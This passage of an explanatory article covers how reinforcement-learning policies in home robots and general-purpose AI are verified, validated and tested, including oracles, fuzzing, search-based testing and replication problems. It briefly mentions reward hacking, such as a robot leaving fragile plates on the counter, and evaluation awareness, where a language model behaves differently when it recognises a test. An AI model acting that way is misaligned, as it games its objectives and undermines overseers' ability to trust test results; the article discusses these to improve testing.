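# Quality assurance and testing of general-purpose AI and home assistant robots before deployment

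## What has to be shown before a general-purpose AI or a home robot is released?

Before releasing or selling a system, a developer does quality assurance to establish that it will behave acceptably in use. This is hardest for products whose uses nobody can list in advance, such as general-purpose AI models and home robots. A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task instead of one fixed function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists producing text, images, video and audio, and performing actions on a computer as examples. A home robot is a mobile robot with one or more arms that its maker sells or intends for varied chores in private homes. Merritt (2026) reported that 1X had opened pre-orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for simple jobs such as unloading the dishwasher and watering plants.

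Developers train both products partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Because engineers do not write out the resulting behaviour, they cannot check it for mistakes by reading it through. *Unlocking the black box*, an article from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, calls for more emphasis on quality assurance and testing, particularly in RL, if such systems are to be safe to deploy.

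### Loading a dishwasher with a child in the room

A home robot may have to load a dishwasher while a two-year-old plays on the kitchen floor. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American robot maker Figure, describes a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen with no child present. It did this in one four-minute run of 61 actions, without human help. The company gives no count of failed attempts, so a buyer learns that the robot can do the chore but not how often it does it badly.

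Verification checks that the robot meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is right for the home where the robot will work. Suppose the specification requires the robot to stop its arms whenever a person comes within half a metre. To verify this, engineers could wheel a child-sized dummy towards the robot from several sides and measure where the arms stop. The robot could pass every trial and still be unfit for a home with a crawling child, because the dummy stood upright. It could also follow the rule and stop with a carving knife at the height of the child's face. SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering, summarises verification as "the system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as "the right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*).

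A maker can also narrow the specification. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the founder of 1X says NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. But an ordinary load of dishes includes knives, and plates come out of the dishwasher hot, so someone still has to test what happens when a family forgets the restriction.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. It can serve verification (the dummy) or validation (a trial in real kitchens). Quality assurance is broader than testing. NIST, the American standards institute, takes its *quality assurance* entry from the international standard ISO 9000, which defines the term as the part of quality management that provides confidence that quality requirements will be met. For the robot, this would include keeping records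 of the training data, inspecting the grippers when they arrive from the supplier, and blocking any software update that performs worse than the last one.

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use, and testing is one part of it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of a vocabulary standard, bases assurance on claims that specify a property, limits on its values, limits on the uncertainty, a duration and a set of conditions. For example, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that, for one year, in homes with children under five, a robot loading a dishwasher will hit a person hard enough to cause a bruise less than once in 100,000 working hours. Testing could show that this claim is false. "The robot is safe around children" is too vague to qualify as a claim. The draft standard counts test results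 as one kind of evidence for a claim, along with inspections, simulations and audits. A safety case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

### How reinforcement learning works

Researchers usually describe RL with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions taken one after another under uncertainty. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

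$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, R, P, \gamma, \mathcal{S}_{\text{init}} \rangle$$

In the kitchen, the symbols stand for these things:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, meaning every situation that could occur: where each plate is, how the robot's joints stand, where the child is and how fast she is moving.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the robot, such as small movements of each joint.
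- $P$ is the transition function, which gives the next state from the present state and the action. It usually involves chance, since a wet plate sometimes slips and sometimes does not.
- $R$ is the reward function, which attaches a number to each step, perhaps +1 for a plate in the rack and −10 for a broken one.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
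- $\mathcal{S}_{\text{init}}$ is the set of states in which a run can begin.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The goal of training is to maximize the average discounted sum of rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

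Training produces a policy, written $\pi$, which is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. A robot's policy has only the camera image to go on, so a child hidden behind an open dishwasher door is part of the state but not part of what the policy observes. Chance affects training through the network's initial settings and the situations it happens to encounter. Developers fix these chance elements with a number called a random seed. Betten and colleagues point out that policies from separate training runs typically behave differently.

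The reward in the list above doesn't account for the child. A policy that knocked her over would score the same as one that reached around her, as long as the plates arrived unbroken. A developer can add a penalty for contact, but a reward may still not fully capture what the developer wants, and training sometimes produces a policy that exploits the difference. Reward hacking means earning the reward, or passing a test, in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a robot with a penalty for broken plates might learn to leave the fragile ones on the counter.

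### What counts as a test

A test needs a starting point, a run and a judgement. Betten and colleagues define a test case as a pair, $x = (s_0, \text{key})$, where $s_0$ is a starting state and the key fixes every random event in the simulator. Running policy $\pi$ on this test case, written $\text{exec}(x, \pi)$, gives a trajectory $\tau$, which records the starting state and then, for each step, the action the policy chose, the state that followed and the reward.

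The same test case and the same policy then always give the same trajectory, so long as the policy takes its most likely action at each step instead of drawing one at random. This is convenient for researchers, but a policy that draws its actions at random in use will sometimes do things that the tested version never did. A physical kitchen also has no key, so a tester can put every plate and the dummy back where they were and still get a different run.

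The test oracle decides whether a run passed or failed. Betten and colleagues build theirs from a testing criterion $TC$, which takes a trajectory and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, so that $O(x, \pi) = TC(\text{exec}(x, \pi))$. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing RL policies, gives a simple example. A spaceship starts at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. The oracle need not agree with the reward, and much of the value of testing comes from this independence. In the kitchen, the oracle can fail a run because the robot touched the child, even if the training reward ignored her.

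An oracle for "no plate broke" is easy to write, but one for "the robot gave the child enough room" or "the medical answer was correct and suitably cautious" is harder. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes the absence or unreliability of an oracle, known as the oracle problem, as a central challenge in testing systems whose correct output is not readily known, such as machine learning components.

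Some tests are impossible to pass. If the run begins with the child already falling against the robot's arm, the two will collide whatever the policy does. Betten and colleagues therefore ask for solvable test cases, meaning cases that some policy could pass, since failing any other case tells us nothing about how good the policy is. Such a failure may still tell us something about the product, because if no policy could have stopped the arm in time, the arm may be too heavy or too fast to use around a child.

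With these pieces in place, the whole task fits into one expression. Betten and colleagues define a software testing problem as

$$P_{ST} = \langle S, D, O, C, U \rangle$$

where $S$ is the system under test, $D$ the domain of inputs it could face, $O$ the oracle, $C$ the constraints on testing, and $U$ a utility function that measures how good a set of tests is. The task is to choose the subset of $D$ that makes $U$ as large as possible without breaking any constraint in $C$.

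Even a crude list of 20 positions for the child, 50 arrangements of dishes, 10 kitchens and 5 kinds of lighting gives 50,000 starting situations. At four minutes a run, one robot would need more than 3,300 hours to try each of them once. Testers must therefore choose which situations to test, and the choice depends on the utility function $U$. Typical utility functions are the share of the domain that the tests cover and the number of faults they find. However, a set of tests that is good at finding faults will contain many awkward situations, so its failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. Testers also need the ordinary rate to support the claim about bruises per 100,000 hours.

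### The layers of a home robot

For a robot, the symbol $S$ covers many components. In many recent designs, the one that interprets the kitchen and the instruction is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to produce actions. At each prediction, the model receives the images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints. It usually returns a "chunk" of several future actions at once, which keeps small errors from building up. If the robot finishes a whole chunk before it takes another image, the model can't respond to a child who walks in halfway through until the next prediction.

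Much of the training is imitation, in which people control the robot remotely (teleoperation) and the model learns to reproduce their movements. One well-known model, $\pi_0$, learned from about 10,000 hours of such data. *HAF* (2026) notes that policies trained only by imitation can remain below their best in real use, so some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, and takes account of how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. For a release decision, the remaining failures, and how many of them would happen near people, matter more than this improvement.

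A faster controller below the vision-language-action model keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained its controller with RL, entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments and over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion to imitate. The controller sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It is a network of 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers could review that code line by line, but the main way to check the network is to run it and measure its behavior. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) reports that NEO also uses an RL controller to walk, sit, kneel and climb stairs.

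Safety functions are, or should be, separate from the learned policy. A safety function is a part of a machine, such as a force limit or an emergency stop, whose only purpose is to prevent or reduce harm. If the motor electronics cut the force when it exceeds a set value, whatever the policy commands, engineers can test the cut-off with ordinary instruments without knowing anything about the policy. NEO's soft body and slow movements, which Merritt mentions, also help reduce harm, without any electronics.

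A home robot may also be operated remotely by a person. NEO has an "Expert Mode" in which, as Road to VR reported, people in virtual-reality headsets operate the robot at times the owner schedules, including for tasks that are too difficult for it. According to a 2026 brief by the news digest OODA Loop, 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. It is therefore unclear whether a successful test shows what the robot can do alone. If a remote operator guided the last three plates into the rack, the test measured a system that includes the operator, the headset and the internet connection, and validation of that system should cover what happens when the connection drops.

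The layers also have to be tested together because, according to Figure, lifting something changes the robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach. A robot may drop a stack of bowls even if its controller walks well with empty hands and its arm policy grips well from a fixed stand.

### Where a general-purpose AI model fits

A large language model, the most common kind of general-purpose AI model, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Reinforcement learning comes later, during post-training. The reward may come from people's ratings of answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and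 less from size alone.

The terms from the kitchen example also apply to a general-purpose AI. The model is the policy. The state includes the conversation so far and, if the model can operate a computer, the condition of the files and programs it can reach. An action is the next piece of text or the next command, and a trajectory is the full record of a session. A test case might consist of a folder of family photographs, a nearly full disk and an instruction to free some space, and the oracle might check that the photographs are still there at the end.

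General-purpose AI and home robots both take on open-ended tasks, so $D$ has no natural boundary. Their behaviour is learned, so a pass on one input is weak evidence that they would pass on a similar one. Developers also update both frequently, and a test result applies only to the version tested. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) describes fleets of robots that share policy updates across a network. Kolhar, a test engineer at Figure writing in a personal capacity, wants testers to check both the mechanism that combines the updates and the resulting policy.

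A home robot can injure a child within a second, and no later correction undoes the injury. A language model does harm mostly through what people or other programs do with its output, which may leave time to catch a mistake, but every copy has the same flaw at once. A developer can test a language model by running thousands of conversations in parallel overnight, whereas a robot trial takes hardware, floor space and time, and must not involve a real toddler. However, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

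Some made-up numbers illustrate how rare failures become frequent in wide use. If a model gave dangerous advice once in a million requests and answered 100 million requests a day, it would give such advice 100 times a day. If a robot injured someone once in 100,000 working hours, and 10,000 households each ran one for two hours a day, someone would be injured every five days on average. A maker testing one robot for two hours a day would wait about 137 years, on average, for the first injury.

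## Why is reinforcement learning hard to test, and is its testing under-developed?

Simula's call for more attention to testing, particularly in RL, comes from an article about Jørn Eirik Betten, a PhD candidate who studies how to test machine-learning software more efficiently. A testing researcher would naturally want more testing, so the claim needs support from other sources.

Betten names three difficulties in RL: understanding the value of every possible state, interpreting the observation received in a given state, and planning over time to foresee the consequences of actions. A policy can fail at any of these, and a tester has to catch the mistake from outside the policy. In the kitchen, the robot might treat a half-open dishwasher door as harmless, mistake a child's sleeve for a dishcloth, or pick up a stack of bowls with nowhere to put it down.

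### Too many situations to try

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, means generating many varied inputs to try to make a system fail. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared several fuzzing methods, partly in the driving simulator CARLA. Each CARLA test is a list of 66 numbers that set things like the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be $2^{66}$ possible tests, or about $7.4 \times 10^{19}$. No method ran more than about 2,400 tests in twelve hours, and at that rate running every possible test would take about 42 trillion years.

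Engineers usually test a sample of cases and assume that the cases in between behave similarly. A shelf that holds 20 kilograms, for example, will also hold 10. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work by Eniser and colleagues showing that a learned policy may succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of several policies and found two main patterns, solid blocks and isolated points. A tester who places a dummy child at evenly spaced positions around the robot will probably find a block of failures, but could easily miss an isolated one.

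Covering the states is also not enough, because the policy acts on observations, which can differ for the same state. According to Simula, machine-learning models are highly sensitive to small changes in sensor data or images. *Gimitest* gives the example of a spaceship whose faulty sensor reports too high an altitude, so the policy fires the engine late and the spaceship crashes. The robot's testers would have to repeat the same kitchen scene with glare on the dishwasher door, with a smear on the lens and with the lights off.

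### No correct answer for a single move

People can test a program that recognises animals in photographs by labelling each photograph and comparing the program's answers with the labels. They cannot label most RL actions this way, because whether it was right to move the gripper two centimetres to the left depends on what happens afterwards. The oracle therefore has to judge the whole trajectory. If a plate breaks at step 900, the oracle records a failure but does not show whether the mistake was a loose grip at step 300 or a fast turn at step 850. If the plate survives, the oracle does not detect the loose grip.

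It is also hard to recognise a run that succeeds but could have gone much better, for example because the arm wasted energy. The oracle would need to know the best achievable result, and in most realistic tasks nobody does. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, work around this with a second policy. They record the tested policy's runs during ordinary safety testing, train a "challenger" on those records, and then start both policies from the same state. They report a fault whenever

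$$R(\tau_{\text{challenger}}) > R(\tau_{\text{tested}}) + \delta$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory and $\delta$ is a margin that the tester chooses. Across five simulated control tasks, they found an average of 2,518 such faults per task. They set $\delta$ to zero, so this count includes cases where the challenger did only slightly better. He and colleagues also argue that if the challenger can't win, the tested policy must already be close to the best possible. This seems too strong, because the challenger learned only from the tested policy's own runs and may never have encountered a better way of doing the task.

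The method also depends on the reward, which is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Gimitest* describes a spaceship that hits the ground at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing quickly. A challenger that landed even faster could earn more reward, making the original look too cautious. He and colleagues treat the reward as the standard of success and its design as a separate research problem. That division is sensible for research, but someone deciding on a release needs to know about both the agent's performance and the reward's design.

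Rewards also become less useful for finding failures as a policy improves. Many testing methods look for runs with low rewards, because these tend to be close to failures, but Lin and colleagues point out that a well-trained policy earns high rewards almost everywhere. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns the same reward, even if the pole nearly fell.

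### Small errors compound

A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so one error can lead to more, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next. Suppose the robot puts a plate one centimetre too far to the left. The rack now looks slightly different from the racks in its training, so the robot is more likely to misplace the next plate, which makes the rack even less familiar. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes this as a known weakness of policies that learn by imitation, whose errors compound when they reach states missing from the training data.

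If a policy gets 99.9% of its steps right, and any wrong step ruins the run, it will complete a 1,000-step run about 37% of the time. It will complete a four-minute run at ten steps a second about 9% of the time. Real policies often recover from mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic, but the tester then also has to check the recovery, in states that arise only after something has gone wrong.

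Testers therefore have to let a policy run, rather than marking its answers on a fixed set of stored images as they could with a classifier. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) observed that most work on verifying neural networks still dealt with single decisions. Old recordings also become much less useful after an update, because the new version may reach different states. Language models have the same problem when they operate a computer. If a model wrongly assumes early in a session that a folder contains only duplicates, that assumption stays in the conversation and affects its later commands.

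### The same training can produce different policies

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games, using the same training script and 200 million simulation steps for each policy. The policies' average scores ranged from 350 to 750 in Breakout, but only from 60 to 75 in Asterix. So the same training procedure can produce one policy that scores twice as high as another, and how much the policies vary depends on the task.

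RL researchers have known for years that results can vary greatly with the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues found that conclusions from a handful of runs could change after a proper statistical analysis, and recommended that researchers report uncertainty ranges instead of single scores.

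Practice has improved since then, although the underlying variation remains. Kang and colleagues repeated every experiment five times with different seeds and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. However, they repeated only the search for failures, not the training, so their results for each task still concern one trained policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) credits much of the field's progress to the habit of publishing code and seeds, but still calls RL experiments brittle and adds that an algorithm can settle on an inferior policy without any sign of it.

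A maker that retrains its robot therefore has to test it again, even if the training procedure is unchanged. If a maker trains ten policies and picks the one with the best test score, part of that policy's lead is probably luck, so the maker should test it again on new cases.

### The Rashomon effect

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different variables. The name comes from an Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In reinforcement learning, people may use the term loosely for equally good policies that behave differently. For example, one robot might load the plates into a dishwasher first and another the glasses, with equally clean results.

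Gross and colleagues use a narrower definition, because researchers already knew that a task can have several optimal strategies. In their version, the policies learn from the same data and take the same actions in the same states during the task, but differ internally, for example in which inputs influence them most.

Their experiment used a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 neural networks to copy it, each with a different random seed. They used imitation rather than RL so that every network would learn from identical data. They then tested the networks with probabilistic model checking, which calculates exact probabilities over every state a policy can reach instead of sampling runs. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.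 The other 18 did not complete the jobs reliably, and some never completed them.

Next, Gross and colleagues took five of the policies that were outwardly identical but differed internally, and gave them more jobs. The table shows the probability that each policy completes all the jobs.

| Jobs | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
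| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.176 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even the most thorough test of the five-job task could not have distinguished these policies, but adding one or two jobs revealed the difference. This is a problem for testing home robots, because families will use them in ways that differ at least slightly from the tests. One version of a robot may be much worse than another in a real kitchen even if both behaved identically in the test kitchen.

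Gross and colleagues also used the variation between policies to reduce the computation needed for checking. They combined the five policies into a rule that permits any action at least one of them would choose. The model of all possible behavior under this rule had 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 for the full taxi task, and it still contained a way to complete all ten jobs. But completing them requires choosing the right action among those permitted, and when the policies chose by voting, they always completed seven jobs but never an eighth. The method also needs a complete formal model of the environment, which is available for a small simulated taxi task but not for a family kitchen.

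### Failures that may not be the policy's fault

Test generators often produce situations that no policy could handle. Betten and colleagues checked automatically generated test cases against a set of strong policies. In roughly 40% to 90% of the cases, depending on the game and the generator, at least one policy passed, which proves that those cases were solvable. The researchers suspect that many of the others were impossible, but proving this would mean ruling out every possible sequence of actions in each case.

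Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same task. This filter excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes genuine failures that both policies share. If neither policy detects a child behind an open door, the resulting collisions won't count. In the driving task, the second policy failed 2.5% of random tests. A raw count of failures is therefore likely to be too high and a filtered count too low, so a tester should report both.

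### Is the testing under-developed?

Researchers have many ways to make a policy fail in simulation but far fewer ways to establish what a passed test shows. Release decisions depend mainly on what a pass shows, so it is fair to call reinforcement learning testing under-developed in this respect.

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. It identifies eleven main gaps, including a lack of validation in real-world applications, and criticises the reliance on simple tasks and "underdeveloped test oracles". Lin and colleagues list how many papers in an earlier review used each test environment. Cart Pole was used in 12 papers, Mountain Car (in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley) in eight, and the CARLA driving simulator in four. None of the nine environments used in more than two papers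 involves a robot arm, a home or a language model. Developers of language models rely on a largely separate set of tests.

The field also has no agreed measure of when a policy has had enough testing. For ordinary software, engineers often measure coverage, such as the share of lines of code that the tests have run. Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, because a single decision runs almost all of the code. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as measuring how unusual each test's sequence of states is. MDPFuzz, a fuzzing tool from 2022, uses this measure to choose its next tests, and its developers reported that it found more faults as a result.

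Mazouni, Gotlieb and two other researchers tried to confirm this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) and found serious bugs in the original program. In one task, it saved the end of each run instead of the start, so later tests began where an earlier run had finished. In another, about one in five of the tests it was supposed to alter were unchanged. They rewrote the tool and tried it on seven tasks. In most cases, it found more faults without the coverage measure. They knew of no earlier replication study in this area, so other published results may contain similar problems.

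Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzing methods and plain random testing twelve hours on each of three tasks. An updated version of MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three, largely because it ran quickly. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks. On one of them, a two-legged walking robot, it found 8,026 crashes, compared with 11,945 for MDPFuzz and 97 for the weakest method. Guided methods did relatively better in the driving simulator, where random testing came fourth. Earlier papers had often left random testing out of their comparisons, so readers could not tell whether a new method did any better.

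The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting situations, which suggests that each one misses a lot. A method can also find many crashes that are of only a few kinds. In the driving task, MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing, but they fell into only two groups of behaviour, while those from random testing fell into about six. A developer who fixed everything MDPFuzz found could still leave most kinds of crash in place.

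Another way to judge a set of tests is mutation testing, which means planting faults and counting how many the tests detect. *DRLMutation*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, develops this method for RL but still describes testing RL systems as "a major open research problem".

Developers can seldom rely on reusing a set of tests, because most methods search for situations that defeat one particular policy. Betten and colleagues found that such situations defeated about 88% of comparable policies in Space Invaders, but only about 25% in Breakout. After retraining, the old tests might therefore be nearly as demanding as before, or most of them might have become easy. Betten and colleagues propose using several policies to select cases that are difficult for policies in general.

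There is also evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning testing is under-developed. Of the 49 studies that Sunba and colleagues reviewed, 57% appeared in 2023 and 2024, so researchers are not neglecting the subject. In 2023 Mazouni and colleagues called for benchmarks and comparison studies, and researchers have since produced the MDPFuzz replication and the comparison by Kang and colleagues, who released their code and data. *Gimitest* is an open-source tool for several kinds of testing, although its developers say that no mature, unified tool existed before it.

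Some of the methods are already useful. Lin and colleagues' approach, which starts with the most difficult situations and then spreads out, cut the resources needed for testing by more than half compared with random testing. Kang and colleagues found that retraining a policy on the crashes usually made it more robust, and they also used the crashes to train monitors that warn of an approaching failure, typically with over 95% accuracy. These results come from simulation, so they don't show that the same methods would work on a robot in a kitchen.

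Companies may also be doing much more testing than they publish. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) is a rare published example, from Sony AI. Training produces many good policies, and developers have to choose one to deploy without being able to test each of them in every condition. The paper's method selects a small set of tests from a larger pool and limits how far its results can differ from those of the whole pool. Morrill and colleagues tried it on poker data and a realistic racing simulator. Robot makers may have equally careful methods or very little. Buyers and regulators cannot tell which, and have no reason to give a maker credit for tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

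## How are reinforcement learning policies tested today?

Researchers mostly test policies by looking for situations in which the policies fail. Their methods differ in how they choose the next situation and what counts as a failure. Results from before 2025 matter mainly as a history of the ideas, because later researchers found faults in several of the experiments.

### Searching for dangerous situations

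In search-based testing, an algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose which situations to test. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano Cordoba and colleagues looked for moments when one wrong move is fatal in the video game Super Mario Bros., where a character has to run and jump past pits and enemies. Their algorithm tries one action after another. Whenever the character dies, the algorithm goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there, until it finds a way to the end of the level.

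Tappler and colleagues call a state "bad" if the character is certain to die no matter what it does next. A boundary state is not bad, but a single action can lead from it to a bad state. For example, a character falling into a pit is in a bad state, and one standing at the edge is in a boundary state. They treat the points on the successful route that the algorithm had to return to as boundary states.

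An action that turns out well once may turn out badly the next time, so the algorithm repeats each action. If the rarest outcome has probability $p$, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence $c$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, testers must repeat every action in every state 22 times if the outcome's probability is 10%, and 2,302 times if it is 0.1%.

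To test a policy, Tappler and colleagues replayed the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then let the policy play for 40 steps. The policy failed the test if the character died. A policy with a large set of possible moves failed about 38% of these tests, and one with only two failed 10%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary states revealed further failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

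For the kitchen robot, a boundary state might be the last moment at which braking would keep the arm from hitting the child. Testing the robot at that moment is much more informative than testing it with the child in another room. But all the boundary states lie along one route, and the policy might normally take a different one. The 38% failure rate also applies to the most dangerous moments, not to an ordinary game.

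Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for whole runs that end in failure. Their tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. It starts with 1,500 random runs. To combine two runs, it finds a point where the policy rates its available actions about equally in both, then joins the beginning of one run to the end of the other. It prefers runs with these properties:

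- The total reward is low.
- A separate model, trained on earlier runs, predicts a high probability of failure.
- The policy's preferred action is only slightly ahead of its second choice, so a small change in the situation could switch them.

A combined run has never happened, so Zolfagharian and colleagues had to check whether the policy would behave that way. When it chose a different action, they replaced its observation with the state from the combined run and tried again. They justify this by noting that the two states were usually very similar and that real sensors are noisy. Even so, some of the failures they counted may depend on the policy receiving a slightly wrong observation.

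One study compared STARLA, a method for testing reinforcement learning policies, with random testing on policies for Cart Pole and Mountain Car. With equal numbers of runs, not counting STARLA's first 1,500, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in Cart Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 in Mountain Car, compared with 390. Counting those 1,500 runs reduced STARLA's advantage from 32% to 25% in Cart Pole and from 19.5% to 11% in Mountain Car.

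The Cart Pole policy was also too poor to release, since about a third of the random runs failed. If a policy failed once in 100,000 runs, the first 1,500 runs would probably contain no failures, and the search would have to rely on failures recorded during training.

Those records can be out of date. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran 4,547 situations from the training log of a simulated parking policy using the finished policy. More than half of the recorded failures (71) became passes, and 20 recorded passes became failures. Researchers evaluating similar tools had previously treated recorded results as correct.

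DreamTest reduces the number of simulator runs by predicting which situations will cause failures. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop, on the policy's training log. Given a new starting situation $c$, such as an arrangement of parked cars, the world model generates $K$ imagined runs and calculates a score:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t q_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

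Here $q_{k,t}$ is the probability that imagined run $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that such an ending would be a failure. Suppose an imagined run has an 80% chance of ending at step 50, with a predicted failure probability of 0.9, and a 20% chance of ending at step 60, with a predicted failure probability of 0.1. Its score is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

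The simulator then runs only the most promising situations, and its result decides whether they count as failures. With the same number of simulator runs, the best version of DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the best earlier method in parking, 22% more with a simulated humanoid and 79% more in a driving task. This approach would be even more valuable where tests are slow, as with a physical robot. But the world model must also predict the policy's actions, so it could miss a failure that begins with an action the policy rarely took in training.

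Lin and colleagues use a simpler strategy that needs neither rewards nor a training log. It places each new test as far as possible from its nearest existing test. If a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, whereas 0.5 would be only 0.2 away. Because this rule tests the edges of the range early, the tester rearranges the scale to put the values expected to be hardest there. In Cart Pole, these are high starting speeds. The strategy works best when the tester judges difficulty correctly. Someone who expects crowded racks to be hardest for a dishwasher robot might test those first and leave a single transparent glass until the end, even if the glass is harder for the robot to see.

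### Fuzzing

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) first examined what should count as a failure by forcing a driving policy to steer fully left or right at random moments during ten-second runs. When they changed one decision in a hundred, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. When they changed half of the decisions, only 11.5% did. The policy usually recovered, so a single strange action is weak evidence of a serious fault. They therefore count only concrete dangerous events, such as collisions, as failures.

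MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting situations and repeatedly picks one to alter. It picks sensitive situations more often, meaning those where a small change has a large effect on the reward. If $R(s)$ is the total reward of a run from situation $s$, and $\Delta s$ is a small random change, the sensitivity is

$$e(s) = |R(s) - R(s + \Delta s)|$$

If the altered situation causes a crash, MDPFuzz records it. Otherwise it adds the situation to the pool if the reward fell or if the run was "fresh", meaning unlike earlier runs. To measure freshness, it estimates how common the run's sequence of states is:

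$$d(s_0) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

$M$ is the number of states in the run. The functions $p$ estimate how densely earlier runs covered a state or a pair of successive states, so each fraction indicates how familiar the step from one state to the next is. A low $d$ means the run is unlike earlier ones.

Pang and colleagues found 598 crashes across five models, running the tool for twelve hours on each. Repairing the models using these crashes eliminated 79% of the crashes. However, the replication by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues found that the freshness measure usually didn't help. The original program had also departed from the published formula by capping each fraction at 1, and it used only some of the states to update its estimates. These choices don't explain the replication's result, because the replication team wrote its own program from the published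 description.

A tester can use a fuzzer to prove that a policy can crash. If the fuzzer finds no crashes in twelve hours, the tester learns only that this fuzzer, with the changes it was allowed to make, found none in that time. The same is true of the search methods.

### Comparing runs and falsifying observations

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody can specify the correct behaviour for a situation but people can predict how the behaviour should change between two situations. If gravity doubles, for example, a landing spaceship should use more thrust. *Gimitest* gives the general form of such a rule for a program $P$ and two inputs $x$ and $y$:

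$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

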